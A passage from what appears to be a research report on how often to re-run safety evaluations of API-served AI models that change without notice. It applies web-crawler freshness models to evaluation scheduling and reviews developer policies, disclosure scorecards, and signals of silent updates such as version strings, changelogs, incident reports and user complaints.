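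Cho and Garcia-Molina found the same pattern with five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day. If a crawler can make five visits a day in total, the best rates are 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 visits a day, respectively. They proved that the best rate always rises and then falls as the change rate increases. The budget and the other pages affect only the scale of this curve. For the three-endpoint fleet, the curve peaks at 4.7 changes a year, where an endpoint would get 2.6 evaluations a year, and falls to zero at the cut-off of 8.8 changes a year. *Maximizing Information Freshness in Caching Systems with Limited Cache Storage Capacity* (2020) finds a similar cut-off for files in a cache. An evaluator would still have to decide whether a schedule that never evaluates some endpoints is acceptable.

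Weights can move an endpoint to the other side of the cut-off. *Crawling the Web* (Cho, 2001) gives an example with six pages and a total of six visits a day. Three pages have weight 1 and three have weight 2, and the pages in each group change once, twice and three times a day. The best rates are 0.78, 0.76 and 0 visits a day for the first group and 1.28, 1.56 and 1.62 for the second. The page that changes three times a day gets no visits at weight 1 but more than any other page at weight 2. Whether an endpoint gets any evaluations can therefore depend on whether the evaluator weights it by user queries or by deployers' decisions.

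### Why equal rates beat proportional rates

When endpoints are weighted equally, evaluating each one in proportion to how often it changes is worse than evaluating them all equally often. Under the proportional schedule, an endpoint that changes ten times as often as another gets ten times as many evaluations.

Proportional rates give every endpoint the same ratio of changes to evaluations, x, and therefore the same freshness. The fleet has 8.9 changes and six evaluations a year, so x is 1.48 and freshness is 0.52 on every endpoint. This schedule uses 4.2 of the six evaluations on the fastest-changing endpoint, where results soon go stale. If the evaluator instead runs two evaluations a year on each endpoint, freshness rises by 0.39 on the slowest endpoint and 0.09 on the middle one, and falls by 0.22 on the fastest.

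Cho and Garcia-Molina prove that equal rates are never worse than proportional ones when all pages matter equally. At a fixed evaluation rate, freshness drops steeply as the change rate rises from zero, then levels off. Mean freshness under equal rates is the average of this curve's values at the pages' change rates. Under proportional rates, it is the curve's value at the average change rate, which is never higher because the curve is convex.

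The difference can be large. Cho and Garcia-Molina crawled about 720,000 pages on 270 websites every day for four months in 1999. From the change rates they observed, they predicted the freshness of a collection of 100 million pages visited on average once a month each. The predicted freshness was 0.12 for proportional rates, 0.57 for equal rates and 0.62 for the optimum. Many pages in their collection changed every day, and a proportional schedule makes most of its visits to those pages.

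In both examples, equal rates achieve most of the optimal mean freshness. An evaluator with little confidence in its estimates of Δ can therefore give every endpoint the same rate without losing much. The loss is larger when the budget is tight. With two evaluations a year for the three-endpoint fleet, mean freshness is 0.42 at the optimum, 0.38 with equal rates and 0.22 with proportional rates.

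These results depend on weights being unrelated to change rates. Coffman and colleagues assumed that a page's weight is proportional to its change rate, and found that proportional visits are then optimal if every visit takes the same time. This follows from the optimality condition, because equal marginal values require equal x when μ/Δ is the same for every endpoint. Cho argues that assuming proportional weights kept Coffman and colleagues from discovering that a crawler should limit visits to pages that change too often.

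For API models, request volume might sometimes be roughly proportional to change rate, for example if most customers use the aliases that providers update most often. If the weights in the fleet are proportional to the change rates, the fastest-changing endpoint receives 71% of requests. Weighted freshness is then 0.52 with proportional evaluation rates and 0.41 with equal rates, which reverses the earlier ranking. An evaluator should check whether its busiest endpoints are also its least stable before choosing equal rates as a default.

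### A formula for larger fleets

Azar and colleagues avoid the trial and error by first solving an easier problem, in which the crawler visits each page at random times, following a Poisson process with rate ξ. At any moment, the copy is fresh if the most recent event on the page was a visit rather than a change, which has probability ξ/(ξ + Δ).

The marginal value is now μΔ/(ξ + Δ)². Setting it equal across endpoints and using the whole budget gives an explicit answer:

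ξᵢ = √(μᵢΔᵢ) × (R + ΣΔ)/Σ√(μΔ) − Δᵢ.

If the formula gives negative rates, the evaluator sets the rate of the endpoint with the lowest μ/Δ to zero and recalculates the rest, repeating until no rate is negative. If the endpoints are first sorted by μ/Δ, a computer can do this in one pass, and the total work for n endpoints grows in proportion to n log n.

For the fleet, equal weights cancel, and the multiplier is (6 + 8.9)/(0.63 + 1.48 + 2.51), or about 3.22. The rates are 1.6, 2.6 and 1.8 evaluations a year. Running the evaluations at random moments would give a mean freshness of 0.52. The evaluator can instead space them evenly at the same rates, which gives 0.61, about 99% of the optimum. Azar and colleagues also report 99% of the optimum in experiments on a synthetic collection of 1,000 pages.

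The crawler turns visit rates into a schedule using a method called earliest deadline first. In each time slot, every page earns credit equal to its share of all visits. Among the pages with positive credit, the crawler visits the one whose next visit is due soonest and deducts one credit from it. This keeps the number of visits to each page within one of its target.

Some evaluators plan by calendar year and need a whole number of evaluations for each endpoint. *Optimal Crawling Strategies for Web Search Engines* covers a version of this problem in which a crawler chooses how many times to visit each page within a fixed period. For the fleet, the best whole numbers are one, two and three evaluations a year, from the slowest-changing endpoint to the fastest. If the evaluations are evenly spaced, mean freshness is within 0.004 of the optimum.

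### Choosing one evaluation at a time

An evaluator can also do without a rota. Whenever there is time and money for another evaluation, it calculates for every endpoint

V(t) = (μ/Δ)(1 − exp(−Δt)(1 + Δt)),

where t is the time since the last full evaluation, and evaluates the endpoint with the highest value.

V is the marginal value from the optimality condition, with the elapsed time in place of the planned gap. Under the optimal schedule, each endpoint's V starts at zero after an evaluation and rises until it reaches Λ, when the next evaluation is due. Evaluating the endpoint with the highest V therefore tends to reproduce the optimal schedule without requiring the evaluator to calculate Λ.

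*Crawling the internet* (Richoux, 2018) describes how Google arrived at this rule. Data scientists had proposed software that would repeatedly calculate the best interval for billions of pages. The engineers who ran the crawler objected that it would replace a few lines of code with tens of thousands, and that nobody would be able to tell why it had failed. The team then noticed that the condition for the optimum already gave each page a score that depended only on that page's weight, change rate and time since the last visit.

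Suppose the evaluator of the three-endpoint fleet has a slot every two months and starts with fresh results for all three. Within a year the rule settles into a repeating cycle of five slots: fastest, middle, fastest, middle, slowest. The slowest endpoint is then evaluated 1.2 times a year and the other two 2.4 times each. Mean freshness is 0.616, compared with 0.620 at the optimum.

The rule gives the slowest endpoint one slot, ten months after its last evaluation and four months after the fastest endpoint's. At that point, the probability that the existing result is stale is 0.28 for the slowest endpoint and 0.88 for the fastest. The rule still picks the slowest because its V is 0.037, compared with 0.033 for the fastest. A new result for the slowest endpoint will stay fresh for two and a half years on average.

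An evaluator who instead always picked the endpoint most likely to be stale would do considerably worse. In the same fleet, this policy evaluates the slowest-changing endpoint only once every two years and eight months, and mean freshness falls to 0.56, below the 0.61 for equal rates. Similarly, Richoux writes that always taking the largest immediate gain would have made Google's crawler give low-value pages too few visits.

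Busa-Fekete and colleagues simulated the V rule on much larger collections and found that it performed about as well as the rota from Azar and colleagues, and close to the theoretical optimum. The V rule is less reliable with a handful of endpoints and a very small budget. With two evaluations a year, the best schedule for the fleet leaves out the fastest-changing endpoint. The V rule includes it, because soon after the other two endpoints are evaluated, their values are lower than its value. The rule therefore evaluates all three in a plain rotation, which gives a mean freshness of 0.38. Mean freshness rises to 0.41 if the evaluator first uses the formula from Azar and colleagues to see which endpoints get a rate of zero, then applies the V rule only to the others.

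The rule's main practical advantage is that evaluators don't need a new plan when circumstances change. If an evaluator loses part of its budget or revises a change rate, it uses the new numbers at the next slot. For a new endpoint with no evaluation on file, t is infinite, so V is μ/Δ, its maximum for that endpoint.

The rule also works when individual providers limit testing. Websites restrict how fast a crawler may visit them, and Richoux shows that pages on a restricted site must reach a higher value before the crawler visits them. A safety evaluator could face a similar limit if a provider allows it only a few large test runs a year. It would then use V to rank that provider's endpoints for those runs, and spend the rest of its budget elsewhere.

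### Evaluations that cost different amounts

So far we have assumed that every evaluation costs the same. In practice, the same test suite can cost much more on a model with higher prices or longer answers, and some endpoints may need more human grading. Richoux's formula doesn't include costs, but a short extension adds them.

Let c be the cost of one full evaluation of an endpoint, and let the budget be a sum of money B, so that Σ cᵢξᵢ = B. The evaluator now compares what an extra dollar buys on each endpoint. At the optimum,

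(μ/(cΔ))(1 − exp(−x)(1 + x))

is the same for every endpoint that gets evaluations. When choosing one evaluation at a time, the evaluator picks the endpoint with the highest V(t)/c. If it cannot yet afford that evaluation, it should generally save up for it, because always buying something cheaper would leave expensive endpoints without evaluations.

When no update signals arrive, a higher evaluation cost has the same effect as a lower weight. An endpoint that costs three times the normal amount to evaluate is evaluated at the same rate as one with the normal cost and a third of the weight.

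Suppose an evaluation costs $30,000 for the slowest-changing endpoint in the fleet and $10,000 for each of the other two, and the annual budget is $60,000. The best schedule is 0.6 evaluations a year for the slowest-changing endpoint and 2.1 for each of the others, which gives a mean freshness of 0.56. Scaling down the original schedule proportionally to fit the budget would have given 0.54. The slowest-changing endpoint is now evaluated about every 21 months instead of every ten, but its result is still fresh 72% of the time.

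## Should a schedule ever leave a model unevaluated?

With only two evaluations a year for the three-endpoint fleet, the schedule that maximises freshness never evaluates the endpoint that changes 6.3 times a year. A search engine can sensibly skip fast-changing pages in the same way, because a stale copy does little damage. Anyone who clicks on the result sees the live page and at worst finds that it no longer matches the search.

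A search engine user can click through from an outdated result to the live page, but someone who reads an old safety score has no current score to check. If an update has made the model more willing to help with cyberattacks, readers may not learn of the problem until somebody is harmed. Also, if an evaluation uncovers a serious flaw and the provider fixes it, users benefit even if the model changes again the following month and the score goes out of date. Average freshness doesn't account for either effect.

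An evaluator who doesn't want to neglect any endpoint can either change what the schedule optimises or keep optimising for freshness and set a minimum number of evaluations for each endpoint. The figures for the fleet below are original calculations.

### Counting the people a stale result misleads

Binary freshness charges an endpoint's full weight μ whenever its result is stale, even if nobody reads the result. *Optimal Crawling Strategies for Web Search Engines* proposes a narrower measure called embarrassment, which is how often a person clicks on a search result and finds that the page is wrong for their query. The weight of page i becomes

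wᵢ = dᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ cⱼₖ bᵢⱼₖ.

Here b is the probability that the search engine shows the page in position j on results page k, c is the probability that someone clicks a result in that position, and d is the probability that a stale copy gives a wrong answer. Multiplying them assumes the three events are independent.

A safety evaluator could use the same steps. Suppose 1,000 people a year compare models on a website, 60% of them see the result for a particular endpoint, and 20% of those act on it. If the result, when stale, misleads one in ten of those who act on it, it misleads 12 people a year if it is always stale and 6 if it is stale half the time.

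This gives better weights, but it can still leave out an endpoint whose results go stale quickly.

### Weighting by expected harm

Embarrassment counts a misleading result about mild rudeness the same as one about biological weapons. To account for severity, the evaluator can weight each endpoint by the number of people who rely on its result multiplied by the average harm when that result is wrong. In the fleet with two evaluations a year, the fastest-changing endpoint starts to receive evaluations once its weight is about 1.5 times that of each of the others.

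The evaluator also has to allow for the chance p that a change affects safety. They can either multiply the weight by p, as the embarrassment formula does with d, or multiply the change rate by p, so that the schedule counts only changes that affect safety.

Whether the evaluator reduces an endpoint's weight or its change rate can determine whether that endpoint gets evaluated. Suppose every change to the two slower endpoints affects safety, but only one in ten changes to the fastest does. If the evaluator multiplies the fastest endpoint's weight by 0.1, that endpoint still gets no evaluations. If the evaluator instead multiplies its change rate by 0.1, the endpoint has only 0.63 relevant changes a year, so a new result usually stays valid for a long time. The best rates are then 0.59, 0.72 and 0.69 evaluations a year, from the slowest endpoint to the fastest.

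Adjusting the change rate is usually better for safety than multiplying the weight, which assumes that a stale result is equally likely to be wrong after one change or ten. If each change has an independent 10% chance of affecting safety, the chance that at least one has done so is 10% after one change and 47% after six. This per-change chance, p, is still a guess for API models, so the evaluator should check how much the schedule depends on it.

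### A penalty for every missed change

Kolobov, Peres and colleagues, in *Staying up to Date with Online Content Changes* (2019), object that if a crawler never revisits some pages, there is no reason to monitor them at all. They replace the fixed penalty for staleness with one that grows with the number n of changes since the last visit:

H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, with H(0) = 0.

The first missed change adds 1 to the penalty, the second adds 0.5 and the third adds 0.33, so later misses still count, but less than the first.

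Like Azar and colleagues, they assume that visits happen at random times, with rate ξ. Looking back from any moment, each event on a page is a change with probability q = Δ/(Δ + ξ) and a visit otherwise. The probability of at least i missed changes is therefore qⁱ. The i-th missed change adds 1/i to the penalty, so the expected penalty is

q + q²/2 + q³/3 + … = −ln(1 − q) = −ln(ξ/(Δ + ξ)).

As ξ approaches zero, this grows without limit. A schedule that ignores a changing page therefore has an infinite cost, and the best rate is never zero. Minimising the weighted total gives

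ξ = (−Δ + √(Δ² + 4μΔ/λ))/2,

where the evaluator adjusts λ until the rates add up to the budget. For a given weight, the rate rises with Δ and then levels off, whereas under binary freshness it eventually falls to zero.

For evenly spaced evaluations, differentiating the average penalty with respect to ξ gives a different marginal value, which is another original calculation:

μ(t − (1 − exp(−Δt))/Δ).

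This is the endpoint's weight multiplied by the expected time its result has been stale since the last evaluation. The evaluator can use this product in place of V and always evaluate the endpoint where it is highest. Because expected stale time keeps growing, the evaluator eventually gets to every endpoint.

The table compares the two objectives for evenly spaced evaluations on the equally weighted fleet.

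| Changes a year | Two evaluations a year: binary freshness | Two a year: growing penalty | Six a year: binary freshness | Six a year: growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2.2 | 1.23 | 0.72 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 6.3 | 0 | 0.89 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Mean freshness | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

With six evaluations a year, the choice of objective makes little difference. With two, the fastest-changing endpoint goes from getting no evaluations to getting the most under the growing penalty. Mean freshness falls to 0.36, below the 0.38 from evaluating every endpoint at the same rate.

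Whether that is worthwhile depends on how changes combine. If each update replaces the model's old behaviour, a result that is five versions old may be no less accurate than one that is one version old, so counting missed changes would exaggerate the problem. But if a provider keeps making small adjustments that build on each other, the model can drift further from the tested version with each one. After n independent adjustments of similar size, the typical error is roughly proportional to √n. Kolobov and colleagues note that their approach also works for penalties such as √n, although the best rates take more computation to find.

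The infinite penalty is also less meaningful than it sounds, because it assumes that the schedule runs forever. If nobody ever retests the fastest endpoint in the fleet, its expected penalty is 2.4 after one year and only 4.7 after ten.

In the workshop version of their paper, Kolobov and colleagues tested the method on 14 weeks of daily crawls of about 20 million web pages. Their schedule's penalty was 31% lower than that of the best earlier method, which visits pages in proportion to their importance. The schedule based on binary freshness had an infinite penalty because it never visited many of the pages. This confirms that the neglect occurs in real collections, but the researchers chose the penalty, so it doesn't show how much harm the neglect would do.

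### What a minimum frequency costs

Setting a minimum is more direct. *Optimal Crawling Strategies for Web Search Engines* describes a scheduler that lets the operator set a minimum and a maximum number of visits for each page. The scheduler first gives every page its minimum, then adds visits one at a time, wherever the next one reduces weighted staleness most. This produces the best schedule within the limits because each extra visit to a page helps less than the one before.

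For the fleet, the cost in freshness is small:

| Total evaluations a year | Minimum for each endpoint | Best rates, slowest to fastest | Mean freshness | Without the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One every two years | 0.64, 0.86, 0.50 | 0.395 | 0.415 |
| 3 | One a year | 1, 1, 1 | 0.462 | 0.478 |
| 6 | One a year | 1.2, 2.3, 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 6 | Two a year | 2, 2, 2 | 0.606 | 0.620 |

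In the first row, the minimum moves half an evaluation a year to the fastest endpoint. Without a minimum, one more evaluation a year would add about 88 fresh days on either of the other endpoints, compared with 58 on the fastest. The loss is therefore modest, less than half the loss from switching to the growing penalty. If the main concern is that some endpoint might never be tested, a minimum is a better choice than the growing penalty.

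A minimum testing frequency can use up the budget when there are many endpoints. Testing all 189 endpoints from the log probability study twice a year would take 378 full evaluations. An evaluator who can't run that many can set shorter intervals for endpoints where a failure would do more harm, and longer ones elsewhere. At each slot, the evaluator first tests any endpoint that has reached its maximum age, and otherwise tests the one with the highest V.

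Some endpoints may still have to go unevaluated. The evaluator should then withdraw the old result or mark it as expired, so that nobody mistakes it for a description of the current model. Deployers may still adopt the model, but they will know they need to test it themselves.

### The rules developers follow now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one of the few developer policies with a fixed reporting interval. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers catastrophic risks from all the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and includes the results of capability and alignment evaluations. The policy doesn't say how old those results may be, so a new report could rely on old tests.

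The policy also requires a separate analysis when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Loosening a safety classifier on an existing model would meet neither condition. Anthropic commits to reporting noteworthy changes to its safeguards, but generally in a later Risk Report, which could be months away.

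Fixed intervals can also lower the quality of testing. Under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and says the extra time made the evaluations better. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The fleet calculations leave this effect out, since they treat every evaluation as equally good.

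OpenAI's published practice centres on new models and updates. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated that April, covers capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI applied the framework that August to an upcoming model, Astra. After a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It also published new tests of disallowed content for its August update to GPT-5.6. In both cases, OpenAI knew it had a new version to test.

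Such policies now have some legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks.

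It is hard to say what would count as a violation. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, partly because many commitments use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Abraham and Bucknall find a similar problem in the EU rules, which refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without making clear when a developer must re-evaluate a model. The European Commission gives an indicative threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning and barely covers changes to filters or system prompts.

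### Triggers for a new evaluation

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing this wording with three triggers. A capability trigger requires a full re-evaluation if a change shifts benchmark scores beyond a set threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or introduces a new dangerous capability. A drift trigger requires the provider to update its documentation if outputs shift beyond a threshold across a large set of prompts. A component trigger requires the provider to disclose, within a fixed period, changes to parts such as system prompts, classifiers and routing. Abraham and Bucknall do not specify the thresholds, and warn that providers might tune their models to the reference tests while behaviour changes elsewhere.

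These rules differ in what somebody has to know before they take effect:

| Rule | What sets it off | Must someone know that the model has changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Three to six months since the last report | No |
| Anthropic's separate analysis | A significantly more capable or risky model | Yes, the developer |
| Capability trigger | A change that shifts capabilities or refusals | Yes, whoever tests the new version |
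| Drift trigger | A measured shift in outputs | No, regular monitoring can reveal it |
| Component trigger | A change to a prompt, filter or other component | Yes, the provider |

An outside evaluator can therefore use a calendar or monitor for drift, but depends on the provider for most of the other triggers. The drift trigger leads only to new documentation, so an evaluator who also wants a safety test has to add that step. A provider that loosens a classifier would have to disclose the change under the component trigger, but a full re-evaluation would follow only if somebody measured a large enough effect.

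A calendar rule limits the age of a result but not the chance that it is stale. Retesting every endpoint in the fleet every six months uses all six evaluations a year. Just before each retest, the old result has an 82% chance of still being fresh on the slowest-changing endpoint and a 4% chance on the fastest.

Outside evaluators may also need permission to test at any minimum frequency. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine model developers had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, and they propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. They also found that the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code calculated from the deployed files. Evaluators who record the hash can later check whether Replicate is still serving the version they tested. None of the other 15 companies in the sample offered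 an equivalent.

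## What signals of an update do vendors and users give, and how reliable are they?

Evaluators who can't verify which model version they are calling can still watch for *update signals*, which are outside hints that the model has changed. Providers publish changelogs, retirement dates and incident reports, and users complain when a model seems worse. The usefulness of these signals depends on their *recall* λ, the probability that a change produces a signal, and their *false-signal rate* ν, the expected number of signals per year that correspond to no change. Delay also matters, because an evaluator who hears of a change five weeks late has spent those weeks presenting a stale result as current.

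The Silent Updates Scorecard, which Abraham and Bucknall published in August 2026, is the widest survey of what providers disclose. It covers nine companies that serve their own models, with 29 questions on each, and seven hosting companies, with four questions about hosting on each. The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23. One person scored the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The scores cover only what companies make public, so a low score doesn't mean that a company changes its models more often.

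### Model names and version strings

An API reply usually includes the name of the model that produced it. Checking that name requires no extra requests, and a new name appears in the first reply after a switch. In February 2026, a user of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, found that GPT-5.3-Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user turned on logging and saw gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 in the model field, according to a post on the forum Hacker News, *Ask HN* (2026). A script that recorded this field would have caught the switch before the user did.

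However, the provider decides what the field contains. *The name is not the model* (2026) reports a case where safety behaviour changed under the same name. A preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received the same 100 harmful requests in repeated runs through OpenRouter, which resolved the name to one dated version throughout. The model complied with 57% of the requests in each of the first two runs, then with 35%, 39% and 19%, all within twelve days. Individual answers were noisy, with 36 of the 100 decisions flipping between the first two runs, but the drop from 57% to 19% is about six standard errors, far more than random sampling would normally produce.

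The author could not establish what caused the drop. OpenRouter offers two routes to this model and labels them as different Google services. Both returned the same version string, but the model complied with about 27% of the requests through one route and only a few percent through the other. A change in the share of requests sent through each route could therefore explain part of the drop. Google's own API gave even less information, since it returned only the alias.

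The system_fingerprint codes that OpenAI used to return changed too often to be useful as signals. Evaluators can learn from documentation which names may change. All nine companies in the Scorecard offer versioned names, and five document a name that customers can use to stay on one version. Only two publish a list showing which snapshot each alias currently refers to. An evaluator who checks such a list every day can learn of a switch almost at once. Google's Vertex AI documentation states only that an auto-updated alias "always points to the latest stable model", so an evaluator has to watch for new stable models. The form of a name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed version. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used undated names for fixed versions, while DeepSeek uses an undated name, deepseek-v4-pro, for an alias.

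Better identifiers would remove much of the need for signals, because an evaluator could match each reply to the version in a published evaluation. None of the nine companies makes this possible. Seven of them publish numerical safety results, but evaluators can't link those results to the model on the API. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives detailed results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. OpenAI's API offers the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't state which snapshot OpenAI tested.

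Anthropic comes closest to showing that its published evaluation results apply to the model it serves. It states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the API is serving the snapshot in the card.

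*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, reached the same result in a second audit. It reviewed public documentation from seven developers and six hosting companies, and none met its full standard for connecting an evaluation to a served model. The documents did not consistently identify the tested version, give a matching API identifier, and explain clearly when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or narrows earlier safety claims. The researchers also probed live services and found that behaviour could vary with the prompt's language, between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, and over 30 days. Without a link to a tested version, they could not attribute these differences to a particular cause.

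### Changelogs and retirement notices

Eight of the nine companies in the Scorecard keep a public changelog or release notes. Most record new models and price changes, but only three or four describe changes in the behaviour of existing models. Abraham and Bucknall write "four of nine" but give the score beside it as 3/9, and their tables don't show which is right. Two companies flag changes relevant to safety, and two offer a machine-readable feed. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* (2026) argues that machine-readable changelogs and version numbers tied to behaviour would make it much easier for researchers to explain why an old result no longer holds.

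The Scorecard counts imply an upper limit on changelogs' recall, the share of changes they reveal. If all nine companies change existing models equally often, and those that document behaviour changes never miss one, changelogs would reveal 33% or 44% of behaviour changes, depending on which count is correct, and 22% of changes relevant to safety. Real recall is lower if the companies leave anything out.

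Changelogs are much more reliable when a provider points an alias to a new model, because companies want customers to know about a launch. DeepSeek's changelog, for example, lists releases under the alias deepseek-chat, but readers can't tell from it how many smaller changes DeepSeek left out.

Most irrelevant changelog entries are easy to filter out by endpoint name. It is harder to tell whether an entry about a chatbot also applies to the API. None of the seven companies that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses, and only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog.

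Retirement notices are the only signal that normally arrives before the change. They give evaluators time to test the replacement, and sometimes the exact date when requests to an old name will start going to a new model. Groq, for instance, automatically moves requests for its older Llama names to newer variants. The notices cover only retirements, and a developer's date may not apply to other companies that serve the same model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed the model until 10 September. Cohere withdrew one of its Command R models in September 2025, but Bedrock kept serving it for another eleven months.

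### Status pages and incident reports

Companies use status pages mainly to report outages. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates on Codex* (2025), a typical entry, reports that requests failed more often than usual for about four hours before the service recovered. Nothing in it suggests that the model's answers changed, so a full safety evaluation in response would have been a waste.

Occasionally a company reports a fault in its model's answers. The best-documented case began in August 2025, when three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's replies worse. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third, a compiler bug, could drop the most probable token from consideration.

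| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The first fault begins, affecting about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 25 to 26 August | The second and third faults begin |
| 29 August | A routine change to load balancing makes the first fault more common, and complaints jump |
| 31 August | The first fault reaches 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour |
| 4 September | Anthropic corrects the routing and starts to roll out the fix |
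| 9 September | Anthropic gives dates for two of the faults on its status page |
| 12 September | Anthropic adds Claude Opus 3 to the affected models |
| 17 September | Anthropic publishes a full technical account |

The dated notice in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) came 35 days after the first fault began and five days after the company started to roll out the fix. An evaluator who reran the Sonnet 4 tests after reading it would have tested a service that was already largely repaired. Opus 4.1 had a similar notice. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), which copies another status entry, is dated 29 August and describes degraded quality that had ended the day before.

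Notices this late are more useful for checking past results than for deciding when to run new tests. A safety test of Sonnet 4 run on 31 August may have included many replies from the wrong servers, so the evaluator should repeat it or mark it as doubtful. Results from July became relevant again once the fix was complete.

Some companies explain incidents outside their changelogs and status pages. The explanations that Chauvin and colleagues cite for the three incidents with Grok's system prompt in 2025 are all posts on X, which an evaluator who followed only changelogs and status pages could have missed. The posts would also have been ambiguous evidence of a change to xAI's API, because the altered prompt belonged to the version of Grok on X. The researchers detected one change on xAI's API and do not connect it to any of the incidents.

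### What user complaints reveal

Users noticed Anthropic's 2025 faults before the company did. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), some users reported worse answers in early August, but the company struggled to distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. It began to investigate in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) also dates most complaints to late August or later.

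The user reports were confusing because users had different problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips, and the faults did not affect them all in the same way. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Their next messages were then likely to go there too, so one person could have a consistently bad session while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

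The postmortem gives several other reasons for the delay. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults occurred. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations also missed the problem. An outside evaluator who ran a full safety evaluation in response to the complaints might therefore have found no difference, either because the faults had little effect on safety or because the tests were not sensitive enough.

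Whether the complaints were a true signal also depended on the provider. At its worst, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI, so for someone evaluating Claude on Vertex AI, the complaints were in practice a false alarm.

A second wave of complaints in spring 2026 was a false alarm even for users of Anthropic's own API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in the company's products. On 4 March Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning that Claude Code requested by default. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the tool keep discarding earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The third change was the April instruction to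 write shorter answers. The changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general decline in the model. Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had pointed to the lower reasoning setting and to an earlier change in how Opus 4.6 decides how much to reason. Anthropic published its full account on 23 April, 50 days after the first of the three changes. Someone testing Claude Code would have been right to treat the complaints as a signal of an update, but the same complaints would have misled someone testing the API for seven weeks.

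Complaints about OpenAI's Codex were also hard to resolve. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the Codex team had found no single large fault, only several smaller ones and shifts in behaviour over time. Ten weeks later, a user traced one real problem to a version of the Codex command-line program from 1 October, which had by then been in circulation for 99 days, according to johnzfitch in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. The fault was in the program on users' computers, so it did not affect evaluations of the model over the API.

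Users sometimes complain about a model that hasn't changed. In August 2024, after complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic said it had changed neither the model nor the system that runs it, in a statement reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison. Complaints can also increase simply because more people are using a model.

User complaints are also likely to miss weakened safeguards more often than almost any other kind of change. Programmers will complain if their tool starts to produce bad code, and so will biologists if the model starts to refuse their harmless questions. But few users would notice if the model became more willing to help with a cyberattack, and those who did might prefer to keep it quiet.

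### Rough values for recall and false signals

These cases can be turned into numbers, although very uncertain ones. The ranges and intervals below are original calculations, apart from the counts themselves.

Chauvin and colleagues detected eight lasting changes in the B3IT field study. Together AI's changelog directly confirmed one of them, so changelogs had a recall of 1/8, or 0.13 (95% interval less than 0.01 to 0.53). Another Together entry may help explain two more changes, on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Counting those raises recall to 3/8, or 0.38 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.76), but an evaluator would have had to treat Together's changelog as a signal about its competitors.

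A range of 0.1 to 0.4 is therefore a reasonable first guess for changes that providers make without a new model name. The range is below the Scorecard's ceiling of 0.44, but this is weak support because the eight changes came from cheap endpoints over 23 days, while the Scorecard count covers developers' own services. Any changelog entry that Chauvin and colleagues overlooked would also raise the first figure.

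Incident reports probably have lower recall. Chauvin's two field studies detected 45 changes and linked none of them to an incident report. If the researchers had looked for a report for every change, this would put recall below about 0.07 with 95% confidence.

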